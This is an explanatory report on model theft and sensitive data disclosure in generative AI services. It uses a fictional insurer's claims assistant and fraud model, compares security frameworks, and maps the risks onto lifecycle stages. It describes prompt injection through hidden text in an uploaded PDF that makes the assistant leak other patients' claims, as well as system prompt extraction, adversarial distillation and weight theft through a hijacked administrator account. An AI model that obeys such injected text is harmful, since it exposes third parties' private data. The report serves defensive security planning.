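# Model theft and sensitive data disclosure in generative AI services: definitions, lifecycle stages and what the controls cover

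## Generative AI services and what can be stolen or leaked from them

A generative AI service is a model that people use through an application or an application programming interface (API), together with the data, software and hardware behind it. An API is the address and message format that one program uses to send requests to another. Chat assistants, coding tools and the drafting features of office software are all generative AI services. An organisation that runs or buys such a service can lose the model itself if somebody copies it or reproduces enough of its behaviour to build a substitute, which security frameworks call model theft. It can also lose confidential information that the service processes or stores, which is usually called sensitive data disclosure. *Large Language Model (LLM) Threats Taxonomy* (Burke, Capotondi and colleagues, 2024) lists both among nine categories of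 threat to services built on large language models, the text-generating models behind most of these products. The taxonomy comes from the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit body that issues guidance on cloud and AI security.

Most large organisations already have tools against theft and leakage. Endpoint protection looks for malicious activity on laptops and other devices, and data loss prevention (DLP) recognises sensitive data and warns about or blocks its movement. But a request to a generative AI service crosses machines that belong to several companies, and software on one machine cannot inspect the others. It therefore helps to identify the routes on which each control can detect or block a loss.

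### One request, from the laptop to the model and back

A fictional health insurer has two AI systems. The first is an assistant for claims handlers, which the insurer bought from a software vendor. It relies on a hosted model, meaning one that runs on another company's servers. The second is the insurer's own model, which scores incoming claims for signs of fraud. The insurer's data team built it by fine-tuning, or further training, a freely downloadable model with 8 billion parameters on ten years of claims decisions. It runs on GPU servers, machines with processors suited to a model's arithmetic, which the insurer rents from a cloud company. The assistant's layout is ordinary. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) uses a healthcare assistant with much the same parts as its representative case: a web application, a platform holding patient records, an orchestrator that calls tools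 in sequence, outside resources such as translators, and the model.

A claims handler opens the assistant in a browser and asks whether a claimant's policy covers a knee operation, pasting in the claimant's name, the policy number and half a page of a medical report. This text is the user prompt, and any software on the laptop with sufficient rights can read it. The laptop also holds a credential, a token that the browser presents so that the handler doesn't have to log in each time. Anyone who copies the token may be able to open the assistant as that handler. The browser then encrypts the message and sends it to the vendor's server, which decrypts it.

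The vendor's application now adds text to the handler's question. It starts with a system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions to the model and may contain business rules the insurer would not want published. It also adds earlier turns from the stored conversation and passages from relevant documents. Fetching documents at the time of a request and placing them in the model's input is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). To prepare for this, the vendor splits the insurer's policy wordings and claims files into passages and converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. When the question arrives, the application converts it in the same way, finds the passages whose numbers are closest, and adds them to the input. Embeddings derive from the text, even though they look meaningless to a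 person, and the retrieval store commonly keeps the passages beside them. If the store does not check the handler's permissions, the handler can receive a file they have no right to read, even without an attack.

*Securing the Agent* (2026) describes how this stage grew from RAG, which made it possible to manipulate the retrieved material, to models that call tools, and then to interfaces that combine the model, tools, retrieval and stored conversation behind one address. Each step inherited the security gaps of the one before. The combined interface is also designed for a single customer organisation per deployment, so a vendor that serves five insurers from one installation has to isolate them from one another itself.

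The application sends the assembled text to the model's API with another credential, an API key. Anyone who has the key can send requests at the vendor's expense and perhaps reach stored data. The text may first pass through a gateway, which Burke and colleagues describe as an intermediary that controls access and filters out malicious content and personal data. It may also pass through a cache that keeps recent inputs and predictions to save computation. On a GPU server, software then splits the text into tokens (numbered pieces of words) and runs them through the model.

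Confidentiality is hard to protect on the GPU server. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a joint paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, explains that the computation needs full access to the inputs, the outputs and the model's parameters. Methods for computing on data that stays encrypted exist, but at the time of the paper they were not mature enough for the scale and speed that AI models require. The handler's prompt, the retrieved claims files and the model are therefore all readable on one machine while it generates the answer.

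The answer returns through the same systems, leaving copies along the way. OpenAI, which both trains models and runs an API, keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, and these may contain prompts and responses. Some API features store further data to work. Eligible customers can avoid part of this retention. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company does not retain their prompts or responses after processing. These terms bind only OpenAI, so the insurer's vendor may still keep a full conversation history in its own database.

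When everything runs on the user's own computer, no other company handles the prompt, but the software can still make copies of it. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) follows a prompt through consumer programs for running models locally, such as LM Studio and Ollama. These programs can copy the prompt while parsing it, rewrite it to fit a template, hold it in memory and write it to disk. Users can infer little about the other stages from a guarantee about one of them.

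Retrieved documents can also expose data through prompt injection, which is text that a model treats as instructions even though its author had no authority to give them. For example, a claimant could submit a PDF containing instructions, in white text on a white background, to look up other patients' claims and put the details into a web link. The model receives the system prompt, the retrieved passages and the handler's question as a single sequence of tokens, and it cannot reliably distinguish the vendor's instructions from the claimant's. If the assistant has permission to search claims and open links, the claimant can obtain the data without malware or a stolen password.

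Several valuable assets are never sent with a request. The developer of the hosted model holds its training data. The insurer's data team holds the fine-tuning set, which contains ten years of medical and financial detail and probably has stray copies on workstations. Model files are kept in storage and in backups. The credentials of the administrators who manage these stores are also assets, since one such account can give access to most of the others.

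### Why a copied file is enough, and why a thief may not need one

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. *What are Weights?*, a glossary entry from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, defines them as the parameters that set the strength of connections between artificial neurons. Training adjusts them repeatedly to reduce the model's errors. Running the model also takes its architecture, which is the order and layout of the calculations, and a program that carries them out. When Meta released its LLaMA model in February 2023, it published that program and the weights separately, according to PBS's *What's the difference between closed, open-source and open-weight AI?* Suitable programs for widely used architectures are free to download, but the weights are very expensive to produce.

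Models with published weights show what someone can do with a copy of the file. Anyone can run such a model outside the developer's own app or API, as Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* notes, and adapt it to new uses. A large recent example is *Kimi K3*, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. According to *I researched the practical GPU specs for Kimi-K3*, a user's post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the released weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Another user, in *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, describes running the downloaded model without Moonshot's help on two servers with eight GPUs each, with about 103 gigabytes of weights per GPU.

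Moonshot gave its file away, and a thief with a secret model's file would be in nearly the same position as someone who downloaded Moonshot's, provided the thief also knew the architecture and could pay for the hardware. Copying 1.56 terabytes over a connection of one gigabit per second takes about three and a half hours. The insurer's fraud model is far smaller. Its 8 billion parameters, at two bytes each, take up 16 gigabytes, which would fit on a cheap memory stick or copy over the same connection in a little over two minutes. Its architecture is public because the data team started from a published model. A copy on the thief's own machines runs without the owner's accounts, usage limits, filters or logs.

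Encrypting the stored weights makes a stolen disk useless to a thief, but the server has to decrypt them to run the model, so security then depends on whoever controls the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attack that gets around the encryption without breaking the cipher. The attacker takes over an administrator's cloud account, finds the encrypted weights and the key that protects them, and edits the access policy so that the account can decrypt the weights. An attacker could bypass the encryption even more simply by finding an unprotected backup.

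Someone without access to a model's file can also imitate the model through distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. In its *Issue Brief* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, distinguishes authorised distillation from adversarial distillation, in which the imitator often breaks the developer's terms of use and has only the teacher's answers to work from. The imitator sends the teacher many chosen questions, saves the answers, and trains a student on the pairs. Where possible, the imitator also extracts the teacher's written reasoning, which is richer training material than a bare answer. The quality of the result depends partly on how many answers the imitator can collect and how much computing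 power is available for training.

The student is not a copy of the weights and may perform well below the teacher, but that may not matter much to a competitor. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three AI laboratories used fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers for training student models. The difference between copying weights and imitating a model is important for defence. Software might notice an unusual transfer when someone copies a file from storage or a server, but an imitator collects material through the answers the service is meant to provide. Frontier Model Forum concedes that every method it lists also has harmless uses, which makes detection hard.

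### Five roles, each with part of the view

The Cloud Security Alliance also maintains a catalogue of controls called the AI Controls Matrix. According to Bregkou's *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (2026), it contains 247 control objectives in 18 domains. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix* (2025) defines five roles for the organisations that must carry out the controls. A model provider develops, trains and distributes models. An orchestrated service provider runs the platform that integrates models and makes them available. An application provider builds the product, an AI customer uses it, and a cloud service provider supplies the infrastructure. In the insurer's assistant, a different company fills each role, and each company's view is roughly as follows.

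| Role | Who fills it | What it can normally observe | What it normally cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI customer | The insurer | Laptops, staff accounts, documents it hands over | Processing on the vendor's servers, the weights, the providers' logs |
| Application provider | The software vendor | Prompts, system prompt, retrieval store, stored conversations, answers | The handler's laptop, the weights, the GPU server |
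| Orchestrated service provider | The platform that runs the model's API | Assembled inputs, answers, request volume per API key, the weights in use | Which handler asked, and documents that retrieval left behind |
| Model provider | The model's developer | Training data, its own copies of the weights | Requests that the platform serves, unless a contract gives access |
| Cloud service provider | The owner of the GPU servers | Storage, traffic volumes and, without special protection, server memory | The laptop, and whether a valid login belongs to a thief |

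Cohere's *Security Model*, part of the documentation for one of the company's hosted products, states that in a conventional deployment the infrastructure provider can read anything in the host's memory. Cohere's alternative places the model in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of the hardware whose contents even the operating system cannot read. The customer encrypts each request so that only this environment can decrypt it. Outsiders can still observe the timing and size of messages and which model the customer calls. The design also makes monitoring harder, because a content filter on the network between the customer and the sealed environment would receive only ciphertext.

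An organisation's roles depend on the system. For its fraud model, the insurer is the customer, the application provider and the platform operator. It also became a model provider when it fine-tuned the model, and only the cloud infrastructure belongs to somebody else. It can observe far more of this path than of the assistant's, and it has more to protect. Responsibilities shift in the same way in the *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project on AI security. Under that framework, the customer of a finished application has no duties at the model layer, whereas a customer that runs its own model on rented infrastructure is responsible at every layer.

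CoSAI works through a case close to the insurer's: a prompt injection gets past a chatbot's safeguards and exposes personal data from a connected database. The model provider is responsible for the model's susceptibility and for documenting known weaknesses, and the platform provider for isolating customers from one another. The application developer is responsible for input checks and for limiting what the chatbot can reach. The organisation that deployed the chatbot should have classified the data and decided which of it the chatbot could use. CoSAI wants exactly one accountable party for each component, and warns that separate contracts otherwise leave gaps that no party oversees. These assignments establish who must fix what, but naming the vendor as accountable in a contract does not let the insurer see into the vendor's servers or detect a leak there with its own tools.

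The customer still has work to do. Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* tells auditors to confirm that a customer does not rely solely on its providers' audits, and to check how it has configured the services it uses. For the insurer, that means asking which claims files the vendor has indexed and which employees can retrieve them. A DLP tool on the handler's laptop may catch the medical report as the handler pastes it in. But if a hidden instruction sends the claims file that the retrieval store adds from the vendor's server directly to an outsider, the tool can't catch it, because the file never passes through the laptop.

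## How security frameworks define the two threats

Security teams look up controls by category, so the name an organisation gives to a loss affects which protections it considers. If somebody copies the insurer's fraud model and the insurer records a theft of intellectual property, it will review access to the model's files. If it records a leak of medical data, because the model was trained on ten years of claims, it will also have to consider the claimants and the regulator. Four frameworks classify such losses: the Cloud Security Alliance's taxonomy, a ranked list of risks from the security community OWASP, a catalogue of attack techniques from the research organisation MITRE, and a classification of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They define data leaks in largely the same way but treat model theft differently, and OWASP's list no longer has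 an entry for it.

### The Cloud Security Alliance's definitions

The Cloud Security Alliance's *CSA Large Language Model (LLM) Threats Taxonomy* (2024) defines each threat in one short paragraph. According to its download page, the taxonomy was released on 10 June 2024 to give the industry a common vocabulary.

Burke and colleagues define sensitive data disclosure as "unauthorized access, exposure, or leakage of sensitive information processed or stored" by the service. Their examples are personal information, proprietary data and confidential documents. The definition is broad. It includes stored information, so an intruder who copies the assistant's conversation database has caused a disclosure even though the model was not involved. Unauthorised access is also enough, so a claims handler who opens a file they have no right to read has caused a disclosure even if the file never leaves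 the insurer.

Model theft is "unauthorized access to, or replication of, the LLM model by malicious actors". Attackers may reverse-engineer the architecture or extract proprietary algorithms and parameters, and the owner may lose intellectual property or face an unauthorised replica. This definition covers both weight theft, where someone copies the files, and model extraction, where someone replicates the model from its answers. The paragraph containing the definition opens with the words "Model Theft (distillation)", but distillation is a poor synonym for model theft because copying a weights file doesn't involve it and developers can legitimately distil their own models.

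The rest of the paragraph is a better guide than the bracketed word "distillation", which makes sense only as one example of unauthorised replication. If it were a synonym, the definition would exclude the hijacked administrator's account and the unprotected backup, which are the simplest ways to get a complete copy. This matters in practice because Burke and colleagues wrote these definitions to support the Alliance's work on a control framework, and the AI Controls Matrix now tags its controls by threat category. A reader who took the word literally could look under model theft for limits on queries and overlook controls that protect files.

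### How OWASP's list changed between 2023 and 2026

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a volunteer community best known for its list of the top ten risks to web applications. Since 2023 it has kept a similar list for applications built on large language models, and the positions of the two threats on that list have changed considerably.

In OWASP's 2023 list, Model Theft was the tenth entry and Sensitive Information Disclosure the sixth. The Model Theft entry, *LLM10*, described roughly the same threats as the Alliance's paragraph but in more detail. For example, an attacker might get into a badly configured model repository, or a disgruntled employee might leak the model. An attacker might also send carefully chosen queries and use the answers to build a "shadow model", an imitation on which to rehearse further attacks. OWASP conceded that such querying can't reproduce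 a language model completely, but described functional replication as a way around the limits of ordinary extraction. In this method, the attacker uses the target model to generate synthetic training data, then fine-tunes a different foundation model on it. Both methods train a second model on the first one's outputs, so both are distillation in the usual sense.

The 2025 edition removed the Model Theft entry and moved part of its content into a new one, *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*. According to OWASP, this risk arises when an application lets users run "excessive and uncontrolled inferences" (an inference is one run of the model on an input). Theft is one possible consequence, along with outages, degraded service and ruinous bills. The new entry's examples still include extraction through the API, functional replication and side-channel attacks, which recover secrets from indirect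 traces of a computation, but no longer include theft from a breached repository or by a disgruntled employee.

Grouping extraction with denial of service makes some sense, because both involve a large number of requests and a quota slows both. OWASP also recommends hiding log probabilities, the numbers that show the likelihood the model assigned to each possible next token, because an imitator can learn more from them than from the answer alone. But the grouping does not fit weight theft, since somebody who copies the insurer's 16-gigabyte file runs no inferences. The 2025 entry still recommends access controls on model repositories and a central inventory of models, and its reading list includes an account of how Meta's LLaMA weights leaked. These measures are sensible, but the entry's own definition leaves out weight theft, and a security manager worried about stolen files would have little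 reason to look for this advice under a title about consumption.

Disclosure rose to second place in the same edition. OWASP's *LLM02:2025 Sensitive Information Disclosure* lists personal details, financial and health records, business data, credentials and legal documents, and adds that the training methods and source code of proprietary models may also be sensitive. It mainly covers what an application reveals through its output, so it is narrower than the Alliance's definition, which includes a stolen database even if a model never repeated its contents. OWASP also added separate entries in 2025 for two related leaks, System Prompt Leakage and Vector and Embedding Weaknesses.

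OWASP (2026) published the current edition in August 2026. Disclosure remains second in the ranking, which now combines a community vote with records of real incidents. Unbounded Consumption, tenth in 2025, is now sixth, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, an article produced in partnership with OWASP. None of the ten entry titles mentions theft.

OWASP's definition of disclosure has widened. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, a summary by a security training company, lists the channels that now count besides the model's answer: arguments passed to tools, written reasoning, retrieved passages, logs, embeddings, and patterns in timing or token counts. This brings OWASP much closer to the Alliance's "processed or stored". Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), by a company that tests software security, reports that severity now depends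 on what a recipient can learn rather than on whether the leaked material reads like ordinary language. Embeddings, for instance, do not read like language but may still reveal the text behind them.

System Prompt Leakage has become Hidden Context Exposure, in eighth place. Hidden context is anything the application puts into the model's input that the user is not meant to see, such as the system prompt, retrieved policy text and tool descriptions. According to SecureFlag's explanation of the entry, exposure becomes a security issue when this material contains or reveals something that makes an attacker more capable, such as a secret or the logic of a policy. The severity can therefore range from trivial to critical. Invicti, a vendor of application security tools, notes in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) that credentials embedded in the context also count as sensitive information disclosure.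 OWASP advises assuming that users can discover all hidden context. The claims assistant's vendor should therefore not rely on the system prompt to stop one handler from accessing another's files.

Vector and Embedding Weaknesses, now ninth, covers a leak that can occur even when the system's answer reveals nothing. HackerDNA describes retrieval systems that search every customer's documents and apply access rules only afterwards. An outsider may then learn about another customer's files from the number of results, their similarity scores or the time the search took. If the insurer's vendor built its retrieval store this way, a rival insurer on the same installation might find out that a certain kind of claim exists without receiving a page of it.

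It is less clear whether the 2026 edition still covers extraction under Unbounded Consumption. Invicti, HackerDNA and Citadelo all describe the revised entry in terms of cost, with an attacker spending almost nothing and making the provider pay for a great deal of computation. None of the three mentions copied models under that heading or says where weight theft now belongs. As SC Media describes it, the Supply Chain entry concerns third-party models and data that were tampered with before they arrived, not model theft.

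### Classification by technique in MITRE ATLAS and NIST

MITRE is an American non-profit that runs research centres for the government. Its ATLAS catalogue records the techniques that attackers use against AI systems, so its entries describe an attacker's actions more than the owner's loss. The list of related frameworks in OWASP's *LLM10:2025 無制限の消費 (Unbounded Consumption)*, the Japanese translation of its 2025 entry, includes several of these techniques. Two bear directly on theft and leakage. They are exfiltration via the inference API, in which the attacker sends queries and keeps the answers, and exfiltration via cyber means, in which the attacker breaks in and copies files as in any other intrusion.

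Each category in this division includes both threats. Exfiltration via the inference API covers both recovering private training data and extracting the model, because the attacker takes both through the same interface. Exfiltration via cyber means covers both a stolen weights file and a stolen claims archive. This division is more useful for choosing controls than a division by asset, because a limit on queries can slow everything that leaves through the API but does nothing about a copied backup, whatever the backup contains. The same list of frameworks also links to an older OWASP list for machine learning in general, which has a Model Theft entry, so the category remains in OWASP's work as a whole.

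NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2) groups attacks by the attacker's goal. Burke and colleagues drew on the 2023 edition for the Alliance's taxonomy. The 2025 edition classes model extraction as a privacy attack, along with training data reconstruction and membership inference, which means working out whether a particular record was in the training set. NIST applies the term to any attack that recovers confidential information about a model or its data. The classification deals with attacks on machine learning itself, so it has no separate class for conventional intrusions, such as using a stolen administrator's password to copy the weights.

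### Where the two threats overlap

A stolen model can expose private data. In 2023 OWASP listed access to sensitive information "contained within the model" among the effects of model theft. The insurer's fraud model may have retained details from the claims it was trained on, and a thief can query the copy in private for months. Models vary in how much they retain, so the insurer would have to test its own before it could safely treat the loss of the weights as purely commercial.

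Leaked data can also make a model easier to copy. OWASP cites a 2019 attack called Proof Pudding, in which disclosed training data helped attackers extract a model behind an email filter and then get messages past the filter. Stopping the disclosure would have made the theft harder.

The definitions also overlap. Burke and colleagues list the weights among the data assets of a service, along with user sessions, logs and training data. Because proprietary data counts as sensitive and the service stores the weights, copying them meets the Alliance's definitions of both sensitive data disclosure and model theft. In the taxonomy's list of impacts, loss of confidentiality includes exposure of the data, the output and "the model itself". OWASP's disclosure entry also mentions proprietary algorithms. On the strictest reading of these passages, model theft would be a special case of disclosure and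 would need no category of its own.

It still seems better to let one event belong to both categories than to merge them, because the two kinds of loss differ. Even one page of a leaked medical report harms the patient as soon as the wrong person reads it. A fragment of a weights file is usually of little use, and the owner's main loss comes when somebody can run or sell a working model. The amount of data also varies, from a few lines of text to more than a terabyte, as do the tools that might detect the transfer.

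Listing causes and results as separate threats adds to the confusion. The Alliance puts prompt injection under model manipulation, and OWASP ranks it first on its list, but an injected instruction often matters only because it leads to a data leak. One incident can then fall under two entries, one for the attack method and one for the loss. According to Invicti, the 2026 edition of the OWASP list covers models that work as components inside an application, while a separate OWASP list, first published in December 2025, covers agents, meaning models that use tools and act with some independence. An assistant that reads claims and opens web links falls partly under both lists.

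### Whether distillation through a paid API is theft

The frameworks disagree on what to call it when a competitor trains a student model on a provider's answers against the provider's terms, but without breaking into any system or copying any files. For example, the competitor might open an account in its own name and pay the normal price for several million answers.

The Alliance's definition includes the word "distillation", which suggests that distillation is model theft. The same sentence requires the replication to be unauthorised and the actor to be malicious. A ban in the terms of use arguably makes the replication unauthorised. Malice is harder to establish, and the taxonomy does not specify whether knowingly breaking a contract for commercial gain counts as malicious.

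In its 2023 entry, OWASP treated model replication as an attack only in some settings. It noted that researchers had successfully used one language model to train another, and said that in this research "model replication is not an attack". It then warned that an attacker could apply the same approach to a proprietary model with a public API. The two cases differ only in purpose and permission. The 2025 entry left out the remark about research and described functional replication simply as something attackers do, though its reading list still included Alpaca, a model that academics at Stanford University built by this method. ATLAS and NIST describe the technique regardless of whether the person sending the queries has paid.

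"Breach of contract" describes training a competing model on a provider's answers more exactly than "theft" does. The provider still has its model and has received its fee, and the competitor's model is not a copy. "Theft" also suggests that the provider has lost control of a file. The case for calling it theft is that the competitor obtains, without permission, part of an ability that the provider paid to develop, and may use it to undercut the provider. The competitor paid for the answers, but this bought only a limited right to use them. The case is stronger when the competitor uses fraudulent accounts, as Anthropic reported of three laboratories, because the access itself is then unauthorised, as well as the later use of the answers.

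The narrower usage, which counts distillation as model theft only when it is unauthorised, seems more defensible. An incident report should state whether the imitator lacked permission to use the account or only lacked permission to train on the answers. The Frontier Model Forum similarly distinguishes authorised from adversarial distillation. A technical control can do little on its own to establish whether distillation is authorised, because the permission is set out in a contract that monitoring software does not check. The provider can observe who holds the account, how many requests arrive and whether they follow a pattern, but it has to infer the purpose from that.

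The cost-based wording of OWASP's 2026 edition concerns attackers who cause expensive computation while spending almost nothing themselves. It is a poor fit for a competitor that pays full price for every answer. A spending cap will not stop a competitor that stays within the budget or spreads its queries over a longer period.

### Six events under each framework

The table applies each framework's wording to six events, most of them from the insurer's two systems. The frameworks do not discuss these events, so the entries are interpretations, and some events fit more than one category.

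| Event | Cloud Security Alliance (2024) | OWASP (2023) | OWASP (2025 and 2026) | MITRE ATLAS | NIST AI 100-2 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder uses an administrator's account to copy the fraud model's weights | Model theft; also sensitive data disclosure | Model Theft | Outside every entry's definition, though the 2025 text recommends repository controls | Exfiltration via cyber means | No class |
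| A competitor pays for API access and trains a student on the answers, against the terms | Model theft, if the competitor counts as malicious | Model Theft | Unbounded Consumption in 2025; unclear in 2026 | Exfiltration via the inference API | Privacy attack: model extraction |
| An outsider prompts the hosted model until it repeats a medical record from its training data | Sensitive data disclosure | Sensitive Information Disclosure | Sensitive Information Disclosure | Exfiltration via the inference API | Privacy attack: data extraction |
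| A claims handler pastes a medical report into a public chatbot that the insurer has not approved | Sensitive data disclosure, on a broad reading | Only if an answer later reveals the report | Only if the report later leaks | No technique, as there is no attacker | No class, as there is no attacker |
| A user persuades the assistant to repeat its system prompt | Sensitive data disclosure, if the prompt is confidential | Sensitive Information Disclosure | System Prompt Leakage in 2025; Hidden Context Exposure in 2026 | System prompt extraction | Privacy attack: prompt extraction |
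| Hidden text in a claimant's PDF makes the assistant send out other patients' claims | Model manipulation, then sensitive data disclosure | Prompt Injection and Sensitive Information Disclosure | Prompt Injection, Sensitive Information Disclosure and Excessive Agency | Prompt injection, then data leakage | Indirect prompt injection |

The frameworks agree most about the recited medical record and least about the copied weights, even though most people would readily call copying the weights model theft. An insurer that used only OWASP's current list to plan its defences could work through all ten entries without asking who can download the fraud model. Using the Alliance's taxonomy or ATLAS would lead it directly to that question.

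The frameworks also differ on whether pasting the report is itself a disclosure. The handler is authorised to read the report and means no harm, but the insurer loses control of it as soon as the text reaches the chatbot's provider. OWASP warns users about supplying sensitive data that a model "may later" disclose, which places the disclosure after the paste. *Sensitive information disclosure*, government guidance from the Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man, likewise treats pasting as a cause of disclosure, which happens when the text comes out through sharing, logs or misuse of context. The Alliance's wording can cover the paste itself, if "exposure" includes giving the report to a company with no right to hold it. The moment of pasting matters more to the insurer because its DLP tool on the laptop can act only then.

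Cross-references between the frameworks only partly solve this problem. The 2026 edition of OWASP's list has an appendix that maps its ten risks to nine other schemes, which Invicti lists as including ATLAS and the AI Controls Matrix but not AI 100-2. OWASP also offers a separate crosswalk to established security and compliance frameworks, announced in September (OWASP, 2026). A mapping can lead from an OWASP entry to the nearest controls elsewhere, but it can't help with an event that has no OWASP entry. Weight theft has none, so an organisation that relies on OWASP's list has to add it to its own risk register. For the copied fraud model, that register would need to record the weights and the claims data as separate losses, along with the administrator's account through which both left.

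## Which lifecycle stages each threat affects

An insurer that records its fraud model's weights and its claims data as separate assets also needs to know when somebody could take each one. The claims data exists long before the first user logs in, and copies of both usually remain after the service closes. Burke and colleagues divide a service's life into six stages: preparation, development, evaluation and validation, deployment, delivery, and service retirement. They drew partly on ISO/IEC 5338, an international standard for the life cycle of AI systems. They list assets and threats but do not match the threats to stages, so a security team has to do this itself by checking which assets exist at each stage.

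The stages also overlap. When a model's performance declines, the operator may retrain it on newer data, which restarts preparation while customers still use the old version. If the insurer retrains its fraud model every year, it will sometimes hold raw data, half-trained weights and a running service at once.

### Preparation and development

During preparation, a team collects, cleans, labels and stores its data. For the fraud model, the insurer's data team exports ten years of claims decisions, marks the confirmed frauds and removes names. The team holds the export, the cloud company stores it, and a contractor may do some of the labelling. Each step tends to create a new file, so the original export, names included, can easily outlast the anonymised version meant to replace it. A badly configured storage folder, or an analyst who downloads a sample to a laptop, is enough to cause a disclosure.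 Burke and colleagues call a chain of custody for the data a "must have", mainly to prevent tampering, but the insurer could also use it to see who has held a copy.

Model theft is barely possible at this stage because the insurer has no weights of its own yet and will start from a published model that anyone can download.

Soon after training begins, the training software starts saving regular checkpoints, which are copies of the weights, so that the team can resume after a crash. A two-day run that saves every hour leaves 48 checkpoints of the insurer's model, or 768 gigabytes at 16 gigabytes each. Burke and colleagues advise developers to experiment with different settings, which means more runs and more checkpoints. A late checkpoint may perform almost as well as the finished model, and the team probably guards it less carefully. Some teams instead train an adapter, a small set of extra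 weights used with an unchanged base model. An adapter often takes up less than a gigabyte, yet it contains everything the insurer added, and a thief can download the base model.

The checkpoints sit on rented GPU servers, in shared storage and sometimes on the workstations where researchers try them out. Auditors who follow Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) compare the provider's list of models with its training job logs and deployment pipelines, which can turn up forgotten models. They also check that the provider signs its weights and checkpoints. OWASP's *Development-time threats* similarly recommends recording a checksum (a short code computed from the file) after training and comparing it before deployment. Signatures and checksums can show that someone has altered a file, but not that someone has copied it, because copying doesn't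 change the original.

Developers of new kinds of model have another asset at this stage, their knowledge of how to build them. RAND, an American non-profit research organisation, notes in a report on such "algorithmic insights" that they are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads. A company therefore can't gather them in one place and guard them there, as it can with its weights.

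Development also spreads private data. Researchers print sample claims in their notebooks (documents that mix code with its results), and error logs may record the claim a program was processing when it failed. The model may also memorise some of the text in the claims.

### Evaluation and deployment

Evaluation often involves people from outside the team. Burke and colleagues recommend expert reviewers, realistic trials and red teams, which attack a model to find its weaknesses. A developer can give an outside tester the model file or an account. With the file, the tester can examine the model's internals, but the developer then has a copy on a machine it doesn't control and can only ask the tester to delete it. With an account, the developer keeps the file but the tester can collect the model's answers, so evaluation is usually the first stage at which an outsider could attempt model extraction.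 The Alliance's auditors check that testing includes extraction attempts, so a developer has to distinguish its own testers' attempts from a real attack.

The test data needs protection too. Burke and colleagues want it to closely resemble the data the model will handle in use, and the insurer's easiest source is recent real claims. If a red team gets the model to reproduce a medical report, the red team's findings will contain that report.

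In deployment, the developer moves the model into the systems that will serve users. Burke and colleagues suggest packaging it with its software libraries and data in a container, a self-contained unit that runs on any suitable server. Anyone who can download the container from the registry where the company stores such packages may get both the weights and a program to run them. Each server added when scaling up holds another copy, and old versions kept in case an update fails still contain their weights. Credentials also need protection, and the Alliance's guidelines have auditors verify that a key management system holds them and review how often the provider replaces them.

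For the claims assistant, deployment is when the vendor connects the hosted model to the insurer's files. The vendor builds the retrieval store, installs connectors to other systems and decides what each connector can read. A mistake at this stage may cause no loss for months. If a connector can read every claim when it needs only open ones, no harm results until a curious handler looks up closed claims or a hidden instruction causes the assistant to retrieve them.

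### Delivery and retirement

During delivery, the period of daily use, every request adds to the stock of private data, mostly in the software vendor's logs and stored conversations. If the assistant keeps a memory between conversations, a diagnosis that a handler mentioned in January may affect an answer in June. Handlers may also disclose private data in feedback, for example by describing a claimant's condition to explain why an answer was wrong. Burke and colleagues recommend using feedback to guide retraining, which can carry this data from one model's delivery into the next model's preparation.

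An imitator has the best opportunity for extraction during delivery, because the service answers large numbers of queries from strangers. Attackers can still steal the weights from the servers, the registry or the backups.

Both threats can arise when a model is retired. Burke and colleagues suggest archiving the model with its code, configuration files and training data, for audits or later reuse. This is sensible, but anyone who stole the archive would have the weights, the means of running them and ten years of claims. Burke and colleagues also tell organisations to delete personal data as the law requires. The insurer cannot fully do both, because its training data is largely personal, so it would have to decide which records an auditor really needs.

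For models that nobody will reuse, Burke and colleagues recommend secure disposal, including shredding the disks or degaussing them (erasing them with a strong magnetic field). Degaussing works on magnetic hard drives but not on solid-state drives, which store data as electric charge. The insurer can't shred a cloud company's disks, but it can delete its files, destroy the encryption keys and ask the provider for evidence of disposal. Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3* lists controls for secure disposal, key destruction and equipment that leaves the site. Copies held by testers, contractors and the assistant's vendor are harder to account for, and the insurer may have to rely on its contracts.

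### How long each loss remains possible

An attacker can steal weights at any time from the first checkpoint until the owner destroys the last copy. Extraction requires a model that answers queries, so it is possible mainly from evaluation to the end of delivery, though insiders who can run a checkpoint can also do it during development. Closing the API stops new extraction immediately, but an imitator can keep training a student model on the answers already collected.

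A query limit has no further use once the insurer switches the fraud model off, but access controls on the archived weights may have to last for years because the weights can still be valuable. A fraudster who has them can rewrite an invented claim until the old model gives it a low fraud score, then submit it to the insurer. This might work against a newer model trained on much the same claims.

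Private data can enter at one lifecycle stage and be disclosed several stages later. Suppose an insurer trains a model on customer claims, including one that Anna Berg made after a knee operation. During preparation, a script deletes the columns containing her name and policy number but misses a surgeon's letter in the free-text notes that calls her "Mrs Berg" and mentions a rare clotting disorder. The training software then passes the letter through the model several times. Afterwards, the model may be able to reproduce parts of the letter, as researchers have shown with other models' training text, even though nobody could find it by searching the weights for her name.

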